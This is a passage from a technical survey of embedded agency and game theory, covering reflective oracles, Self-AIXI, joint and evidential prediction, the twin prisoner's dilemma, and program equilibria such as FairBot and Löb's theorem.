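Suppose the class had two strategies, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and "always tails" with weight 1/4. In the first round, Q plays heads with probability 1/2, tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise never stops. Say the oracle completes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. If the move is heads, D is 0.6, and in the second round Q plays heads with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Say the oracle completes this to 0.9. ζ then gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is above 1/2, the initial weight of "always heads". In general, multiplying the rounds together cancels every D, so ζ(h) is at least w · π(h), and w can serve as the constant c. Because Q is on the list of machines, ζ is also one of the strategies it mixes.

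The remaining step is to show that the class contains best responses. Against any opponent in the class, a machine with the oracle can estimate the value of each move from above and below, because distant rounds count for little. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 50 rounds makes up about 0.5% of the total. The machine can't tell from these estimates whether two moves are exactly tied, which is the difficulty Leike and Hutter met with AIXI. It therefore asks the oracle to compare the moves, as the agent does in the single-round game. If they are tied, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer gives a best response.

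The best response to ζ is therefore in the class, and ζ gives it a positive share. Two players who both start from ζ each have a grain of truth about the other, although neither is more powerful.

Wyeth and colleagues use the recursion theorem again for players who know each other's strategies. Each player's program obtains the text of all the programs, computes the environment that the other players create, and plays a best response to it. This gives a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, and each player's strategy is also optimal after histories that never occur.

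### What the players learn

Leike and colleagues were the first to solve the grain of truth problem for a rich class, but their 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. They also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied when the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies the theorem needs. Leike and colleagues had also said that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues supply the construction above and extend the oracle from two symbols to any finite number.

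| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, the players know | Their own payoffs and the possible moves | Neither the game nor that other players exist |
| They choose by | Best response to ζ | Thompson sampling |
| What converges | With probability one, play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium and stays close | At each late round, each player is very likely to be within ε of its best response |

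In a known game of matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up playing heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often, without ever deciding to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. However, the class may not contain that response, and the oracle's random answers take its place.

The second column requires a different method, because a grain of truth isn't enough when the game is unknown. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The first wins when the coins match, so it wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round by adapting to the other. Each correctly predicts the results of its own routine, but starts out nearly certain that any departure from it will lead to zero reward for ever,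 so neither tries.

Thompson sampling gets players out of such routines. A player draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that world were the real one. It continues until the remaining future has lost most of its weight, then draws again. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, the future loses half its weight in seven rounds. The player waits longer between draws as the game goes on. Its experience is varied enough for it to learn to act almost optimally in every world in its class. Since the other players are part of that world, each player ends up close to a best response to what the others actually do.

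Thompson sampling needs an explicit list of weights that add up to 1, so the trick with Q doesn't work here. The players also learn only about situations that arise in the game, so they may still be wrong about how an opponent would answer a move that nobody makes. Leike and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when the game is unknown.

### How the result avoids the impossibility theorems

The oracle's class does not satisfy purity, one of the conditions that Nachbar proved incompatible. In the form that Wyeth and colleagues use, purity requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves to which the randomised one gives at least some minimum probability.

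A diagonal argument gives a strategy without a companion. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about which move machine T_t is more likely to make, and makes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears on the list of machines T_1, T_2, and so on. If it is T_57, in round 57 it makes a move that the diagonal strategy never makes after that history, so it can't be the companion.

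Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, which rules out exact ties between moves. The theory of reflective oracles allows only payoffs that a program can compute, and there are countably many of these, so a random draw from a continuous range almost never yields one. The oracle can also create exact ties. It assigns outputs to machines that don't stop, and these outputs affect every player's forecast, so they can be set to give two moves exactly the same value.

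Foster and Young's players formed their beliefs without knowing anything about each other's payoffs. Players who consult a reflective oracle already have compatible beliefs, because the oracle must be consistent about every machine, including the ones that compute both players' payoffs. This agrees with Nachbar's remark that learnable and consistent beliefs must include some equilibrium assumption.

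### Approximating the oracle

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that one of them is limit-computable. Their procedure lists all queries in order and searches for consistent answers:

1. At stage k, consider tables that answer the first k queries with probabilities in steps of 2^(−k).
2. Check a table by running each machine in those queries for k steps, over every possible sequence of coin tosses, and comparing the results with the answers.
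3. If the table passes, refine it slightly and go on to stage k + 1. If no refinement passes, go back and change an earlier answer.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely many times. Every answer therefore converges to a final value. With such an oracle, the equilibrium strategies and the Thompson sampling strategies are limit-computable too.

This doesn't provide a usable algorithm. Stage 10 already has more than 10^30 possible tables, though it covers only ten queries and runs machines for only ten steps. There is also no way to tell when an answer has settled, since a failure at a much later stage may overturn it. Stopping the search and using the current table gives a computable oracle, and no computable oracle is reflective, because a machine could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite.

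Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine, and then do the opposite. Because the reflective oracle can answer randomly and can assign outputs to machines that never stop, its answers hide whether a machine halts.

With this oracle, the class contains all computable strategies and some but not all limit-computable ones. The result is therefore compatible with the proof that no limit-computable predictor does as well as all the others.

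### Whether the players would share an oracle

All these convergence theorems assume that the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it.

A coordination game shows what can go wrong when players have different oracles. Suppose A and B each gain by making the same choice. A's oracle implies that both will play heads, and B's implies that both will play tails. Each oracle is consistent, but A plays heads and B plays tails, each certain that they will match. If they keep playing, A could learn that B always plays tails, because the class contains every computable strategy, whichever oracle A has. But B could also use its oracle to play a strategy that A cannot compute with its own, and then A has no guarantee of learning it. Such strategies exist because every probability distribution over sequences is computable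 with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable.

Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people, who have roughly equal computing power and limited time, have to stop reasoning about each other's reasoning at some point, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of where they stop. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share an oracle, which would represent common expectations such as which side of the road to drive on. Common expectations could plausibly settle a choice between two equilibria, but the theorems require agreement about every machine on the list.

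A shared oracle is a more plausible assumption for exact copies than for strangers. The search for the oracle can follow fixed rules, so two copies that run it in the same order and stop at the same stage will have the same table. They would then agree even on questions that the table gets wrong. But the table would only approximate the oracle, so the theorems would not hold exactly. The copies also need independent sources of randomness. If they used the same random bits in matching pennies, their coins could match in every round, and the player who wins on a match would always win.

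In their slides, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expected real predictors to need a way to represent uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as what another predictor's program will output, and presented the oracle as a step towards a theory of such uncertainty. Wyeth and colleagues find it most sensible to assume an oracle when a single agent uses it to model both itself and its environment. The agent then doesn't have to agree with other agents on which oracle to use, and the environment need not use one at all, as long as it belongs to the class of environments the agent considers.

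## Agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's

AIXI predicts the world but not its own actions. In Hutter's formula, actions are inputs that AIXI can set to any value, and no hypothesis assigns them a probability. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot controlled by AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

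An agent without beliefs about its own actions also can't use those actions as evidence about a copy. People make this kind of inference easily. For example, someone about to take the last biscuit has some reason to think that an identical twin would take it too. To reason like this, an agent must be uncertain about its own policy (the rule that gives its action after every possible history) and learn about that policy from experience.

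### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, use self-prediction to replace most of AIXI's planning. AIXI searches through every possible future before each action, then discards the work and starts again. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, with a weight w(ν) for each environment ν, and adds a mixture over policies it might be following, with a weight ω(π) for each policy π. After each action, it raises the weights of the policies that made that action likely. The value of taking action a after history h is

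Q(h, a) = Σ(π) ω(π) · Σ(ν) w(ν) · Q(π, ν, h, a),

where Q(π, ν, h, a) is the discounted reward that the agent would expect in environment ν if it took action a now and followed policy π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h, a).

The agent therefore optimises only its current action and forecasts all its later ones. By its own estimate, the action it picks is at least as good as what the policy mixture predicted. The mixture then learns from that action, so its later forecasts include the improvement. MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, similarly trains a network to predict the moves its own search selects. Catt and colleagues also compared simple approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five test environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

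Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected gap between the value Self-AIXI achieves and the best value AIXI could achieve from the same point shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's mixture of policies includes its own, which gives it a grain of truth about itself. They left open which interesting classes of policies satisfy this assumption. The class of all computable policies is not an easy answer, because Self-AIXI is incomputable when its environments include every computable one.

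Wyeth and colleagues showed that the class of policies they had built with a reflective oracle for players in games is suitable for Self-AIXI, because it contains Self-AIXI's own choice rule. A machine with the oracle can compare the values Q(h, a) of different actions the same way it finds a best response to an opponent.

### Sink or swim

The proof also needs a condition that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". An agent's shortfall is the gap between the value of its behaviour and the best possible value. The condition requires that the expected shortfall after the worst action is not much larger than after the action the agent takes. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, it may be at most about 11% larger. They conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth thinks the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion,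 and gives a counterexample in which an agent has to swim to reach a better island.

Suppose that staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. The agent has one chance to jump in, and once in the water it can either swim or sink. Its mixture contains three policies:

| Policy | Weight at first | Weight after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, but swim if ever in the water | 0.7 | 0 |
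| Jump and swim | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Jump and sink | 0.2 | 2/3 |

A jump would rule out the first policy, so the agent expects that after jumping it would swim with probability 1/3. It therefore values jumping at only 1/3 and stays where it is. But once in the water, its choice rule would select swimming, worth 1, over sinking, worth 0. The agent follows the first policy in the table, so its mixture contains a grain of truth, and its forecasts of everything it does are correct. It is wrong about what it would do after a jump, but it never jumps, so it never discovers the mistake. AIXI would plan both steps together and reach the island.

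This calculation updates the policy weights on the jump itself. Catt and colleagues' printed formula uses the weights from before the action, so the agent expects to swim with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and jumps. Wyeth and colleagues regard the printed version as a slip because it doesn't fit the rest of the paper. They note that it would also change how the agent reasons, since the agent would consider its action's consequences but no longer treat the action as evidence about what sort of agent it is.

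Wyeth tried to replace the condition with the more transparent one that the agent is almost certain it will keep choosing by the same rule. He published a proof that such an agent does nearly as well as possible, but later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. No one has yet shown that any combination of policies and environments meets the original condition, so whether Self-AIXI converges to AIXI remains unproven.

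### A single mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI learns about itself and about the world separately: its actions change only the weights of policies, and its percepts change only the weights of environments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, an agent that uses a single mixture for both. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each hypothesis is a program that prints both the agent's actions and the world's responses. Each action raises the weight of the programs that predicted it, and those programs may also make different predictions about the world than the other programs do.

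Planning with this mixture makes joint AIXI's actions too hard to compute for any of its own hypotheses to generate them. Since the theorems about a grain of truth don't apply, Wyeth and Hutter look at the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They place the agent in a world that returns each action to it as its next percept. Using a 2011 result by Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some endless sequence of actions the mixture never learns this rule. The total probability it gives to the percepts falls to zero, even though each action determines the percept that follows. AIXI's ordinary mixture, which takes actions as inputs, keeps that total above a fixed positive number forever.

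Joint AIXI has no hypothesis that covers only the repeating world. Every program that repeats actions correctly must also predict the next action, and it loses weight when that prediction is wrong. An adversary can choose an incomputable sequence of actions that no program in the mixture predicts for long.

The failure also depends on Solomonoff's mixture giving some probability to the sequence stopping. Suppose the mixture gives probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1, 0.1 to it being 0, and 0.3 to the sequence stopping. Normalising divides the first two by their total, 0.7, which raises them to about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that a mixture normalised at every step learns any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

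A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce the sequences on which its mixture fails. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Reflective oracles remove this difficulty too, because the agent's actions then come from a machine in its hypothesis class. Wyeth also found that, with a shared oracle, the single mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures differ by at most a constant factor in the probability they give to any history. Whether an agent starts with joint or separate beliefs about itself and the world, it can learn if the two are connected. The constant matters little in a long game, but in a single meeting with a copy the agent can rely only on its initial beliefs.

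### Hypotheses about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) develops joint prediction into a theory of agents that meet others like themselves. Each hypothesis, called a universe and written λ, gives a probability to every sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. It covers how the agent learns and how everything around it behaves, including other agents.

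The agent's overall forecast ρ is a weighted mixture of universes, and it updates the weights twice in each round:

1. After taking action a, it multiplies the weight of each universe by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h), where h is the history so far.
2. After receiving percept e, it multiplies the new weight by λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps its forecasts of percepts but replaces its forecast of its own actions with that policy. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected reward. This requires ρ to give every possible history a positive probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". If the agent were completely certain that it would not take some action, calculating the probability of each percept after that action would require dividing by zero. According to Wyeth, an agent that reads its own source code might become almost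 certain of its next action. Its estimates for the alternatives would then rest on very unlikely hypotheses, a related problem that he thinks needs further study.

Meulemans and colleagues want to avoid the endless regress that arises when learning agents predict each other. Earlier methods trained an agent to anticipate how other agents learn, but often assumed that the others weren't doing the same. A universe describes all the agents at once, including what they believe about each other, so the agent doesn't need a separate model for each level of the regress. If every agent's mixture contains a grain of truth, their forecasts converge to the true probabilities and so become consistent with one another.

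The grain-of-truth requirement is again hard to meet, because the true universe contains agents that use the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues meet it in two ways. They extend the theory of reflective oracles to joint prediction, and they define a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use to make their predictions. They prove that such a predictor exists.

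They also see their agents as an idealised version of AI systems built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict text and other data. Like the theory's agents, such a system uses a single model to predict both its own outputs and the responses to them. But the proofs provide a grain of truth only for ideal predictors, and a trained network may not have one.

### Why simplicity favours similar agents

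A prior that favours short programs also favours universes in which agents resemble each other, because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two dissimilar ones. Meulemans and colleagues mention two common sources of similarity. Agents may share an origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or organisms with the same genes, or they may have independently arrived at similar solutions to the same task.

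Suppose describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, ignoring everything else in it. Describing a universe with two copies of one agent takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction, of perhaps 20 bits, to run the same program again. The universe with copies therefore has 2^980 times as much weight as any particular universe with two unrelated agents.

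The agent should still not expect to meet a copy. The other agent could be running any of up to 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, and together these have more weight than the copy. Given its own program, the agent would put the probability that the other is a copy at around 2^(−20), or one in a million. If it treated the two programs as independent, the figure would be about 2^(−1000). Suppose the two agents keep making the same choices, and the other hypotheses together give each match a probability of 1/2. The copy hypothesis then reaches even odds after about 20 matches, instead of about 1,000.

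Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with a Solomonoff-style prior, an agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information, so the agent always learns something about one by learning about the other. They do not prove that the amount is large, and a weak connection may not be enough to change the agent's behaviour.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players move at the same time and cannot communicate.

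Let q be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 with probability q and otherwise nothing, so it expects 3q. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability q and 5 with probability 1 − q, so it expects q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperation is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.714).

| Probability of a match | Expected payoff if the agent cooperates | Expected payoff if it defects |
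|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Its choice doesn't cause the copy's, so the agent treats the copy's probability of cooperating as a fixed number p. It expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting is better for every value of p, which is why the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built with reflective oracles defect against copies they predict perfectly.

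The agents of Meulemans and colleagues reason evidentially, and this changes which outcomes are stable. Meulemans and colleagues define an "embedded equilibrium", a counterpart of the Nash equilibrium in which each player also considers how its choices are connected with the others'. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, though it isn't a Nash equilibrium. The researchers prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to a weaker, subjective version, in which each player does nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs about these connections. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices that nobody makes.

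An agent can know that its copy will make the same choice without knowing what that choice will be. Suppose the agent is certain that their choices will match but hasn't decided what to do, and thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It must then also give the copy a 50% chance of cooperating. It learns what the copy will do only by making its own decision. Someone who had already run the program would know the copy's move in advance, but the agent can't work it out just from knowing that the choices will match.

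An agent can also predict an opponent's move well when its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move. For example, it might have good evidence that the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, whatever the agent does. It should then defect, even by evidential reasoning, because its expected payoff is 4.8 if it defects and 2.85 if it cooperates.

Knowing that its copy will make the same move is enough for an agent to cooperate, but it doesn't help in games where players want to outwit each other. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that is certain its copy will make the same throw expects a tie whatever it does. Running the same program doesn't guarantee the same move, since copies may have different memories or make random choices independently.

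### Evidence or intervention

The causal objection is that an agent is mistaken to treat its own action as evidence about the world. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, calls this mistake "learning from one's own actions" and argues that it arises easily in agents that learn by watching others. Suppose an agent has watched commuters who check the weather forecast and carry umbrellas only on days when it will rain. The agent hasn't seen today's forecast and gives rain a probability of 1/2. If it picks up an umbrella and treats its own choice as evidence, as it would a commuter's, it becomes certain of rain. It might also leave the umbrella at home because it would treat that as evidence of a dry day.

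The commuters' umbrellas are evidence of rain because the commuters know something that the agent doesn't. The agent's own umbrella isn't, because the agent chose it without that knowledge. Ortega therefore treats the agent's actions as interventions, meaning that the agent sets them from outside the hypotheses and learns nothing from having done so. As in joint AIXI, each hypothesis p generates both actions and observations, but the agent updates its weight only on the observations:

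w(p | history) ∝ w(p) · Π(k) p(oₖ | everything before oₖ),

where oₖ is the kth observation. Taking an action leaves every weight unchanged until the world responds.

A small set of universes for the twin prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on this rule:

| The agent | The copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.4 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.1 |
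| Defects | Cooperates | 0.1 |

Before it acts, the agent gives the copy a 50% chance of cooperating. Under the rule that Meulemans and colleagues use, deciding to cooperate rules out the universes in which the agent defects, and the chance that the copy cooperates rises to 80%. Under this rule, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. Under Ortega's rule, the chance stays at 50%, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3. An agent that maximised reward would cooperate under the first rule and defect under the second. Ortega's own agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and takes the action that hypothesis generates, instead of maximising reward, so here it would cooperate half the time.

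Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that uses essentially the same updating rule as Ortega's. They show that, up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's ordinary mixture does. It can therefore learn the world that repeats the agent's actions, even when an adversary picks them. The causal rule lets the agent learn in a case where joint AIXI can fail, but it also discards the evidence that a copy's choice will match the agent's own.

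Meulemans and colleagues considered a causal version of their theory and gave two reasons for preferring the evidential one. The evidential version allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and it is closer to how foundation models work, since they estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason fully answers the objection. A causal theorist can agree that evidential twins earn 3 each and causal twins only 1, and still say that each evidential twin would have earned 5 by defecting while the other's choice stayed the same. And a method that is convenient to compute with current models may not be rational.

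A better reply is that the umbrella and twin cases differ. The agent's choice to carry an umbrella has no connection with the weather. If the agent's mixture includes an accurate description of this case, experience will increase the description's weight, and the agent will stop treating its umbrella as a sign of rain. In the twin case, the two choices are connected because the same program produces both. An evidential agent with correct beliefs would therefore avoid the umbrella mistake and still cooperate with its twin. But an agent that is still learning may get both cases wrong, and neither theory guarantees that it will have learned enough before it meets a copy. Wyeth expects evidence from one's own actions to matter in games against copies, perhaps with an oracle chosen to favour cooperation, but he has not yet studied these games.

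The choice of rule may matter less if the twins play many rounds. If their moves always match, the agent's percepts also fit a world that repeats its actions. An agent that comes to believe it is in such a world will cooperate under either rule, since it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. AIXI could reach the same belief, because its hypotheses include such worlds. The belief would be false, since the twin runs its own program and doesn't copy the agent, but it would correctly predict every move the twin made.

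## Agents that reason from each other's source code

An evidential agent cooperates with its twin because it treats its own choice as evidence of the twin's. If the two can read each other's programs, each can instead try to work out the other's choice from its code. Running the code doesn't work, because each simulation would start another, but an agent can sometimes work out what a program will do without running it to the end.

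### Comparing the texts

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then picks a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

In the prisoner's dilemma that the grim-trigger players repeated, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Suppose two players play this game only once, and both submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player earns 3. If one player submitted a different program, the opponent's program would defect, and that player would earn at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

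The program predicts its copy's move with certainty and very little computation, because it only checks that the two programs' texts match and never works through the copy's instructions. If the texts match, the copy's check must succeed too. Even a causal reasoner has a reason to submit this program, because submitting a different one would change how the opponent's program responds.

Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce many other outcomes. The players must be able to reach the payoffs by choosing their moves independently, and each must get at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. For example, A could cooperate 60% of the time while B always cooperates, which gives A 3.4 and B 1.8. B has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would earn it at most 1. The two programs have the same text but play differently because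 each also receives its player's number.

Adding a space or harmlessly reordering the instructions is enough to break the agreement. Programmers who haven't spoken beforehand are unlikely to write identical code. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between programs, recalled an early tournament in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winner had contained those words and defected anyway.

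### Löb's theorem and FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, LaVictoire, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its agent FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. PA is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and it can also be used to describe how programs run.

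Two FairBots seem bound to defect, since each waits for a proof about the other and neither makes the first move. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. The FairBots in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states:

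If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every statement P, since a proof is supposed to guarantee truth. According to the theorem, PA can do this only for the statements it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then P". Logic permits such sentences for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text.
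2. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then PA proves "if PA proves ψ, then P". It also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give a proof of P. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □P.
3. By assumption, PA proves □P → P. It therefore proves □ψ → P.
4. This last statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
5. PA can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and with step 3 it proves P.

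Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA proved P, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself. This follows from their code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both searches succeed and both players cooperate. There is no regress because neither program runs the other. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different languages, provided PA can prove that both follow the rule.

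Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the two moves are only labels, so the argument works whether or not cooperation is good for the players. If both programs defect when they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, the same argument shows that both defect. The designer therefore has to choose which statement the programs try to prove.

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as PA proves only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof may assume that PA is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot ever defects, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything and FairBot would always cooperate.

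| Program | Against its exact copy | Against its copy with an added space | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

An agent can prove an important fact about its copy even when the copy's behaviour as a whole is undecidable. Suppose a program follows FairBot's rule in the prisoner's dilemma, but when someone gives it the text of another program, it runs that program and reports when it stops. No method can decide, for every text, whether the program will ever report. Two copies can still prove that they will cooperate, because their cooperation depends on only a few lines of their code.

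Proof-based agents can also fail to recognise a willing partner. Bárász and colleagues describe variants of FairBot that wait for proofs in stronger and stronger systems. If an agent's moves depend only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, and it defects against an unconditional defector, it will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the slower variants.

### Proof searches with a limit

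As defined so far, FairBot can't be run as a program, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Critch limits each FairBot to searching proofs of at most k characters, and it defects if it finds none that works. Löb's theorem doesn't carry over automatically, because each step of its proof can lengthen the proofs involved, possibly beyond the limit.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with proof-length limit k cooperate. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For efficient proof systems, f need only grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of k.

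The logarithm appears because a single general proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to one value only requires writing that value down, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. Suppose the proof of cooperation is 10,000 + 50·log₂ k characters long. With a limit of k = 5,000 characters, the proof would be about 10,600 characters long, so neither FairBot finds it and both defect. With k = 20,000, it is about 10,700 characters long, so both find it and cooperate. Filan remarked that the limit only has to be "the length of that paper", meaning Critch's.

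The search now always ends, but it could take too long to be practical. If the system has 50 symbols, there are more than 10^18,000 texts of 10,700 characters, which is too many for a program to try in practice. Checking a finished proof is quick, so a designer could supply the right proof and have the program try it first.

The agents in Critch's theorem don't need the same limit or the same code. Each only has to cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, where "short enough" allows for the length of the other's program. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their moves at the same time. Neither program could exploit the other by printing "defect" at the last moment, because a program that did this wouldn't be FairBot, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates.

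### Ending the simulation by chance

An agent can also run its opponent's code if something stops the regress. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move.

When two of these programs play each other with ε = 0.05, each level of simulation has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last. The chain therefore averages 20 levels, counting the outermost, and exceeds 100 levels only about 0.6% of the time. The innermost program cooperates and each level above it copies that move, so both players are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

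If a player instead submits a program that always defects, the opponent cooperates only with probability ε. With the payoffs above, the player's expected payoff is 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 for ε = 0.05, compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting would give a higher expected payoff only if ε were above 2/3.

Each level of simulation needs fresh random bits. If a simulated copy reused the original's bits, it would make the same draw, and 95% of the time the chain of simulations would never end. But with independent bits, the simulation shows only what the opponent might do. If the opponent chooses its move by tossing a fair coin, the simulated move matches the real one half the time.

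More players cause a different problem. With three, each program has to run two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the total can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence:

1. Each program counts the entries that come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the greatest depth its simulations may reach.
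2. If T is 0, the program moves at once.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on versions of the sequence with some of the first entries removed. Each simulation then has a smaller T, so the process must end.

These programs can reach nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem if they have a shared sequence, including outcomes that need three or more players to punish a defector. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that work by simulation can reach all of the theorem's outcomes without a shared sequence.

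Agents that use different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed this for FairBot and his own program. His program either cooperates outright or does what FairBot does, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, so such a proof would make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. PrudentBot also cooperates with both programs, provided it tolerates the small chance that Oesterheld's program cooperates with a defector. The program that compares source text cooperates with none of them.

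### Why an agent can't approve all its copy's proofs

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust a copy. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false, though nobody knows it. It still seems safe to say that if our axioms prove it, it is true. But if the axioms proved that if-then claim, then by Löb's theorem they would also prove the false hypothesis.

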